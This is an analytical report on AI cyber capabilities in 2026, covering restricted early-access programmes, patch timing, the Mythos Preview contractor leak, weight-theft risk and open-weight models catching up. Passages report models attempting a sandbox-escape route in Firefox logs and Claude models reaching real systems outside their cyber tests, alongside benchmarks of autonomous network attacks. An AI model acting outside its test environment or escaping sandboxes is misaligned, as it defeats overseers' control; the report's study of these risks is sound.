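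Some experts doubted the figures. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic's dashboard now partly addresses this objection. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, and releases the details once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the code to check that Anthropic didn't alter the finding. The hash can't confirm that a flaw is as serious as its rating suggests. Outside reviewers examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated critical or high, and agreed with the rating for 62%.

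### How a patch can help attackers

Once a flaw is patched, attackers can locate it by comparing the old and new versions of the program. With open-source software they don't have to reconstruct the code, because the change is public. A capable model makes the comparison quicker.

The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026, according to figures that IAPS took from the tracking site Zero Day Clock. These averages cover only about 3,500 flaws for which exploits appeared, so they don't describe the typical flaw, which attackers may never use. The latest figure probably also exaggerates the fall, since it leaves out flaws disclosed in April but first exploited months later. But even an average of a few weeks is short compared with the time many organisations take to install a patch.

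Suppose a maintainer publishes a patch in early October, and a criminal group has a working exploit two days later. A hospital that updates its servers every three months, and last did so in September, will stay exposed until December. Before the patch, perhaps nobody outside the developer's circle knew about the flaw, so the hospital is in more danger in October and November than it was in the summer, even though everyone who found and fixed the flaw did their job. A head start can leave the slowest users worse off for a while, unless they also get help installing patches.

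Developers try to limit this by keeping details secret. The convention is to wait about 45 days after a patch comes out before describing the flaw in full, and the browser maker Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months. This secrecy helps less when a model can work out the flaw from the patch alone. Anthropic therefore also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as stricter default settings, a second login step and good records of network activity.

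Organisations often have good reasons for installing patches slowly. The security company TXOne Networks surveyed 150 industrial operators in 2024, in a study cited by IAPS. 48% named a shortage of staff or expertise as a main barrier to patching, and 47% worried about downtime. A bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

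Early access also gives defenders more work. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Across the industry, the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and October 2026, according to Google figures in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Each customer has to test these updates with the same staff as before.

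### Firefox and Linux

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented success. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla later rated 180 of those as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek had initially inferred that many were minor because the official notice credited only three to Claude, but Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff under a few entries.

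A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla usually judges this from how the program crashes, without building an exploit to check. An attacker also normally needs several such bugs to take control of a computer through a web page, so 180 severe bugs give attackers far fewer than 180 ways to do it.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla's engineers had already built a system around Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, to find bugs, create a test proving each one was real and send the bugs to the right people. When they got Mythos Preview, they could swap it in. They had used an older model to shorten their own delay, *d* in the head-start formula. An earlier change to the browser's design also helped. In the logs, the models repeatedly tried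 one route out of the sandbox (the sealed area in which web pages run) and failed because Mozilla had closed the whole route.

There is some evidence that repairs of this kind stop attacks. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest, researchers win prizes for breaking into well-known software. SiliconANGLE reported that two days before the Berlin event, Mozilla patched a flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The most likely explanation is that Mozilla had closed the holes these entrants planned to use. If so, the entrants had found those holes independently, and criminals could have too.

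In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new Firefox bugs that Mozilla rated as high severity, although several generations of models had already searched the browser. Reports differ on how many Mozilla has fixed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says many, *GPT-6 Cyber* from the German technology site Hardwareluxx says more than 60, and ITPro says all. The 81 bugs are fewer than the 180 found in the spring, which could mean that severe bugs are becoming rarer, but the two searches may have differed in effort and method.

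OpenAI also searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Its agents examined a development version from mid-October and reported 2,308 suspected flaws. They reproduced about 1,725 of these and wrote working exploits for 1,169. Many of the exploits relied on the same underlying mistakes, and grouping them by the patch that would fix them left 948 flaws. International Business Times reported that 588 of these were previously unknown. All 948 let someone who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it, so an outside attacker would first need another way in.

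OpenAI sent Linux developers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. After ten days, 61 fixes were in the main version of Linux and another 43 were nearly there, according to Hardwareluxx. The 61 fixes cover about a fifth of the reported flaws, whereas the projects in Anthropic's scans had fixed an eighth of theirs after several months. The ready-made patches probably account for part of the difference. Linux also has many paid developers, which most open-source projects do not. Users are protected only when the companies that package Linux for servers and phones pass on the fixes.

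Nearly all these Linux figures come from OpenAI. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, gave a cautious outside view on 8 November, writing that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true".

It isn't clear that early access has made the world as a whole safer. Google found that the number of flaws attackers were exploiting had risen in 2026 about as fast as the number disclosed. The rise might have been steeper without the trusted-access programmes, but no one can observe what would have happened. IAPS has called for a federal bureau of cyber statistics to collect consistent data on incidents, which would at least show whether organisations with early access suffer fewer of them.

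### Who is left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American technology companies. IAPS noted in April that the group did not seem to include the big manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power stations and waterworks. Anthropic added infrastructure operators in June. Governments outside the first group still need an American company's approval. For example, a central bank that wanted to test its country's payment system with Anthropic's least restricted tier would have to pass the joint review by Anthropic and the US government.

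Hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which Ee and Kraprayoon call "trailing-edge organisations", run important services but have underspent on security for years, and they compete for specialists with banks that pay more. They have mostly got by because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap automated attacks could end that protection. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which one attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations, got into hundreds of servers in under two months and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. British government testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. The model failed their simulated attack on industrial equipment in April, but Anthropic reported in May that the model had since completed both of the testers' attack simulations.

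Glasswing's discoveries are of little use to an organisation that hasn't installed patches from two years ago. Such an organisation needs someone to list its machines, update them and turn off the ones nobody uses.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, opposes tiered access because it thinks the system favours large, well-known firms. It points out that OpenAI's first users of GPT-5.5-Cyber overlapped heavily with Anthropic's partners. It argues that smaller defenders must wait, and that companies have a reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of better products. R Street would let anyone buy the best models. It argues that if a bank and an attacker had the same model, the bank would win because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds.

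The complaint that early access favoured large firms is accurate for the first few months, but the bias was partly deliberate, because fixes to shared software such as Firefox also protect the small organisations that use it. R Street's remedy suits banks better than hospitals. A hospital buys most of its software, can't see the source code and couldn't fix it anyway. Open release would help the hospital mainly through its suppliers, while a ransomware gang could use the model immediately.

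R Street answers that attackers already have comparable tools, so restriction harms only defenders. It cites tests by the start-up Aisle in which all eight open-weight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos had made famous. But the tests don't establish that attackers could do without Mythos, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the job. Aisle also sells flaw-fixing services, so it gains if people believe the threat is already widespread.

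### Help with adoption

IAPS wants the US government to pay for the work that companies neglect. It would secure funding for the public databases of known flaws and for the federal services that help organisations find their unpatched systems. For open-source software, it recommends a programme modelled on a German one that pays both the researcher who finds a flaw and the maintainer who fixes it. This would address the shortage of maintainers' time evident in Anthropic's totals. IAPS also proposes a separate Glasswing for industrial equipment, run by national laboratories with the manufacturers.

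Ee and Kraprayoon cite the federal UPGRADE programme as an example of what adapting the tools involves. It is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospitals, and one team is building a digital copy of a hospital so that engineers can test updates without endangering patients. Ee and Kraprayoon also want governments to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security companies see little profit in small, scattered customers. These ideas are sensible but slow. They expect that training enough skilled staff could take years, and a head start may last only months. Sending engineers to the most important sites would help sooner.

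OpenAI's $1 billion programme is the largest private attempt to reach such organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The company is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a network that shares threat warnings among thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and schools. IAPS had urged Congress to restore the network's federal funding. The pilot includes training and hands-on help, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in it. More than 35 products and services from partner companies also use Daybreak models, so some defenders can benefit through a supplier they already have. Separately, OpenAI approves every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price.

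The credit could pay for far more searching than any group of maintainers or utility staff could act on. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.21 million in fees, so $1 billion would pay for more than 800 searches of that size. A utility that comes to depend on the tools will also need someone to pay for them after the credit runs out.

A smaller OpenAI scheme gives the best sign that this kind of help can work. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credit, access to Daybreak and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), their teams checked code and settings, confirmed the flaws they found, developed patches and verified that the fixes worked, without interrupting the water supply. However, this help came only after the attacks had begun, and OpenAI doesn't say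 how many utilities or flaws were involved.

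## Can restricted models be kept from leaking?

How much of the defenders' head start a leak destroys depends on what got out, as well as on when.

When outsiders use a hosted model without approval, the developer can close the account, leaving them with only what the model has already produced. Suppose a criminal group gets into Mythos for two weeks and finds 20 flaws it can exploit. After the account closes, the group still has those 20 but can't use Mythos to look for more. Each flaw loses value as defenders find and patch it, and defenders keep their head start over everyone else.

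Misuse by an approved user can do the same damage as a leak, though it isn't strictly one because the developer granted the access. The developer can monitor the account, but harmful requests may look the same as an honest tester's. A dishonest employee who works slowly could therefore go unnoticed for longer than an intruder whose behaviour doesn't fit the account.

Stolen weights are much worse, because the thief effectively has an open-weight model. In the worked example, if a thief published the weights in month 4 of a planned 12-month head start, defenders would have fixed 34% of systems instead of 78%. If an intelligence agency stole the weights and kept them secret, a browser maker would still be ahead of ordinary criminals, but not of the agency.

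A developer can disable a hosted model for every customer, but nobody can disable a stolen copy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US government order in June forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers.

### The April 2026 leak of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and live demonstrations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*.

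*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), relaying Bloomberg's account, reports that the group got in partly through the access of one member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. They had used the model continuously and could still reach it when Bloomberg published, but they had not used it for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites and that, according to Bloomberg's source, they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

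Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems of an outside vendor, one of several that help it develop models. It told CBS News that it had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

Anthropic gave a fuller account in its August Risk Report, which The Next Web summarises in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that it received an outside tip in April and then confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and annotate models' answers, had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.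 Anthropic contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

This is very probably the incident that Bloomberg reported. The model, the month and the kind of vendor all match, and two weeks is the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article. But The Next Web does not link the two accounts, and they differ slightly. Anthropic describes several contractors, while the group Bloomberg described reportedly included one.

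If they are the same, the outsiders reached a working version of Anthropic's most restricted model with some of its safeguards missing, and the known result was a few websites. Defenders seem to have lost nothing, but mainly because of who got in. In the worked example, defenders have a month to organise, so a ransomware gang with the same two weeks would have been searching software that nobody had begun to repair. The evidence that the use was harmless also comes largely from the group itself.

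Anthropic was slow to notice the unauthorized access but cut it off quickly once it did. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said that if the model were as dangerous as the marketing implied, poor detection of intruders would be "wildly irresponsible". He suspected that Anthropic was really holding the model back because it lacked computing capacity. The leak is good evidence that Anthropic's detection was poor, but it doesn't show much about what the model can do. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are better evidence of that.

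The Risk Report also disclosed a larger gap. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic thinks that before April someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

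Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and nearly all the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about those eleven months, but it depends on one model's ability to spot biological misuse. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind had become more likely.

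It is hard to tell how much Anthropic changed because of the April leak. It closed the route the same day, and the classifier gap ended that month. It also kept expanding Glasswing. The stricter API key rules in its October programme would limit a repeat, but Anthropic has not linked them to the leak.

The largest changes followed different incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that got into real computer systems during cyber tests because an outside tester's environment was misconfigured. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic responded by setting new rules for outside testers, increasing monitoring and moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Both failures happened in the systems of companies Anthropic had hired.

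### Why a larger circle leaks more

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had announced a group of about 40 companies, but he estimated that thousands of people inside them could use the model.

To illustrate his point with rough numbers, suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. We count people here, rather than members as in the earlier illustration about dishonesty, because any employee can lose a password. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^n.

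| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Expected leaks in a year | Total exposure if each leak lasts two weeks | Total exposure if each lasts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 | Under a day | About an hour |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 | 7 days | Half a day |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 5 | 70 days | 5 days |

The largest of these circles is plausible. Anthropic's top tier allows 25 users per organisation, so if all 200 or so Glasswing members filled their places, there would be about 5,000 users.

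People in one company share a login system, a security team and often the same suppliers, so their risks are correlated, not independent as the simple formula assumes. In the extreme case, 5,000 people work in 50 companies of 100, and each company either leaks completely, with a 0.1% chance, or not at all. The chance of a leak somewhere is then only about 5%, but a single leak exposes 100 accounts. Real organisations fall between this case and full independence, so for a given average risk, the simple formula overstates how often leaks happen and understates how large they can be.

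It also treats the 0.1% as fixed, but when a developer advertises a model as unusually dangerous, more people want to get in, which raises the risk for every account at once.

Some people with access are also riskier than others. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 people each have a 0.01% yearly risk of causing a leak, and the other 500, perhaps contractors on shared machines, each have a 0.91% risk. The average is still 0.1%, and a leak is still almost certain. Removing those 500 reduces the chance of a leak to 36%, whereas removing 500 people at random would change almost nothing. The April case fits this pattern better than it fits Lindner's warning about adding companies to the group, because the leak came through Anthropic's own suppliers, not a Glasswing partner. A developer that counts only its approved defenders will underestimate how many people have access.

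Monitoring does little to prevent lost passwords, but it shortens the time an intruder has, which is why the last two columns of the table differ so much. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the April leak, but only after two weeks of not knowing about it. Detecting it within a day would have cut the exposure by more than 90%.

Anthropic had a poor record of noticing its own problems in 2026. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the first cyber-test incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents involved models acting outside their tests, not people misusing accounts, but a company has to catch both through the same kind of record-checking. Anthropic's failures are unusually visible because it publishes them, and The Next Web found that no rival had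 disclosed anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Monitoring has caught some misuse. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026, and all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which were easier to get than Mythos. This is weak evidence that the restricted models were safe, because few people had Mythos and Anthropic presents only some of its cases. The cases do show that attackers can do harm without access to the top tier. Monitoring may not always require the developer to keep customers' data. In *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system in September that combines automated checks for misuse with a promise not to retain data.

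For model weights, the important figure is the probability of even one theft, because the length of the leak doesn't matter once they are stolen. A developer that catches intruders within a day can reasonably let thousands of people use a hosted model, but not give that many people access to the weights.

### Could someone steal the weights?

RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of AI developers by the attackers they could stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, restates RAND's five levels.

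| Level | Attackers | Budget up to | Length of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers who pick easy targets | $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | $1 million | Several months |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agencies in their routine work | $10 million | A year |
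| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | $1 billion | Several years |

Dean considers a developer to have reached a security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months. A level 3 attacker has about ten experienced professionals, a level 4 attacker about 100 people and a level 5 attacker about 1,000.

This standard is less strict than it sounds. If a company only just meets level 3, and one criminal group of that strength tries every two months, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a year is 26%. In the worked example, that risk alone would reduce the average share of systems fixed during a 12-month head start from 78% to 69%.

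Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2, and that Google might have been at level 3 because it was more established. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at the leading start-ups worked with the weights in their daily research, which makes it hard to stop an insider. If each of 1,000 people leaked at the invented rate of 0.1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak in a year. Dean was more pessimistic. He assumed that 0.5% of the staff with access to important research secrets, or five in 1,000, were already passing them to a rival state, and that this would rise to 1% in 2026. He based the 0.5% roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

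He expected the American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, mainly by limiting how much data could leave their data centres. This protects weights better than research ideas, because the weights file is enormous, while an employee can remember an idea. Dean thought that even a fairly amateur attempt could obtain important ideas from an American developer. Stolen ideas help rivals build their own models, so a developer could keep its weights safe and still lose part of its head start.

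Levels 4 and 5 are much further off. Dean thinks that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months even with a top-priority government effort. Security professionals he polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees probably worry about theft more than most of their colleagues do, but they also know more about it.

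Developers' own statements from 2026 are less precise. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness, and it listed preventing theft among the main areas. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, it admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with that model but that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable ones. These statements don't show outsiders whether the company could stop theft by a criminal syndicate, let alone by an intelligence agency.

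Outside checks have not filled the gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand an external audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare the draft report with internal records, and the 24-minute review criticized one section as more reassuring than the records justified. Anthropic was also planning an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but it would cover the incidents in cyber tests, not the protection of weights.

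### The real leak and the theft in *AI 2027*

In February 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese agents copy the weights of a model never released to the public. The Mythos leak came ten months earlier and was far smaller. Outsiders used a hosted model for about two weeks, took no weights, and lost access within hours of the tip. Both breaches involved someone with legitimate access, an OpenBrain administrator in the scenario and a contractor in the Mythos case.

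The comparison is less reassuring about detection. Dean expects the American government to learn of the fictional theft within a month. Anthropic took about two weeks to learn, from a tip, that a few hobbyists were using its model, even though they were showing it to a journalist. An intelligence agency would be more careful and would have no reason to tell anyone.

Lindner drew a stronger conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence. His inference is plausible for hosted access in April, when a supplier's weak controls let outsiders in, but copying a model's weights is much harder than reaching the model through a vendor. Anthropic said nobody took the weights in this incident. That statement covers only one route into the company's systems, and a skilled thief would probably have chosen another.

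## How soon do others build the same capability?

If nobody leaks a restricted model, the head start it gives lasts until someone else builds its equal. A rival company may train one and keep it on its own servers, or a developer may publish the weights of one for anyone to download. Either can save time through distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs. In 2026, rivals took between two weeks and about four months to match Claude Mythos Preview, depending on the test. Open-weight models had matched it on a few tests by autumn, but probably not overall.

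### Rival laboratories

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

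OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the figure as 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's short expert-level tasks, 71.4% against 68.6%. On this evidence, Anthropic's lead lasted about two weeks.

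Mythos Preview's lead probably lasted longer than it appeared to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why the two models looked equal. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, whereas Glasswing partners got a stronger one, and several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference between them. A newer version tested by AISI finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10, it also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed.

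Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, putting OpenAI roughly 4 months behind. These estimates are uncertain (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

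By August OpenAI had nearly caught up with Anthropic on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to figures that the Chinese developer Z.ai published that month and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

When a rival builds the same capability, attackers don't necessarily get it. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.5 and gave only vetted users access with fewer restrictions, so criminals still couldn't use it freely. But one of the companies with the capability could be careless, and the number of such companies keeps growing. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks attack skills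 increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a company that only wants to sell a better coding assistant will end up with a model that has these skills too.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model with the same ability ends the head start, because nobody can vet its users. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months.

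AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and capped how much text it could process. For each open-weight model, it then looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, matched a closed model released five months earlier. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

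Other estimates fall in or near the same range. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a hacking task a model can complete, put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. The latest cyber estimate, from October, is *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which used Epoch's cyber index.

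| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General ability, best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber abilities overall, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

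The estimates use different tests, so the rise from AISI's 4 months to Epoch's 6 or 7 doesn't show that the gap is widening. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them a little and overstated the gap. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that part of the extra gap may come from outside hosting companies that run the open models badly.

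All these lags are counted back from a new open-weight model to the older closed model it equals. The head start from Mythos Preview is the time from April 2026 until an open-weight model catches up with it. That could be a good deal longer than 4 to 7 months, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. On Epoch's index, it scored what the trend would have predicted for the best closed model in November 2026. If open-weight models improve at the trend rate and stay 4 to 7 months behind the trend for closed models, they will reach that level between March and June 2027, which is 11 to 14 months after Project Glasswing began. Epoch's uncertainty about the size of the jump widens this range to 7 to 20 months.

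In the worked example, a head start of 11 to 14 months lets defenders fix 75% to 84% of systems before attackers have the tool, compared with 34% for a head start of 4 months. The extrapolation assumes that open-weight developers don't make a similar jump. AISI warned in July that its measured lag couldn't be used to predict whether they would, and within weeks there were signs that they might.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

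The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and announced that the weights would follow by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview first did. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 30% one, so average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, and well short of the 22 that Mythos Preview reached in its first test.

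Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 didn't achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August and came closer. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model has to trigger known flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result means little because Epoch had already judged that the benchmark was close to its practical maximum. Its 54.4% on ExploitBench is more striking, since GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% two months before. Z.ai has an incentive to flatter its own products, but its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with CAISI's independent measurements.

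Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an article from a Romanian news agency, reproduces a social-media post that gives Mythos Preview 57.2 on CAISI's run of ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 would then be within three points of it, four months later. But the 57.2 seems low. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, yet Mythos 5 scores 78.0% in Z.ai's table. The lower figure may come from a less favourable set-up.

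Epoch's index, which doesn't depend on one benchmark, suggests a larger gap. GLM-5.3 scored at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months before GLM-5.3 launched. That was January or February 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. So probably no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview overall by October, although GLM-5.3 was much closer on exploit writing than the trend would have suggested.

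Z.ai ran a small tiered-access programme. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested the model. Z.ai presented the model as an "open shield" for defenders, offered free scans to open-source maintainers, and acknowledged that after publication it couldn't control what people did with the weights. Defenders in the worked example need a month to organise, so they would have repaired nothing in those two weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in response that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, but the test results mostly support his warning.

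In November the evaluation company Vals tested a downloadable DeepSeek model against GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI offers with looser safeguards to approved Daybreak users. According to Mediafax, which cites WIRED, GPT-6 Sol met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and DeepSeek met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another organisation's, and GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives to DeepSeek's 21. The result shows that open-weight models are close to one of the approved tiers but not to the top one, because GPT-6 Sol is not OpenAI's strongest cyber model.

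### Could cheaper models already find the same flaws?

Some critics say there was never much to replicate. They can point to Aisle's test of open-weight models on the FreeBSD flaw, although Aisle, not the models, had done the searching.

Epoch reviewed the wider evidence and had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, which earlier models could rarely carry through to arbitrary code execution. It was unsure whether the model was also a large advance in finding flaws, because no benchmark for that skill could still distinguish the best models. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and a large budget for an older model might have produced some of the same rise.

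The critics' strongest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code many people and several AI tools had already searched for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, in which case the result is weaker evidence about less thoroughly searched software.

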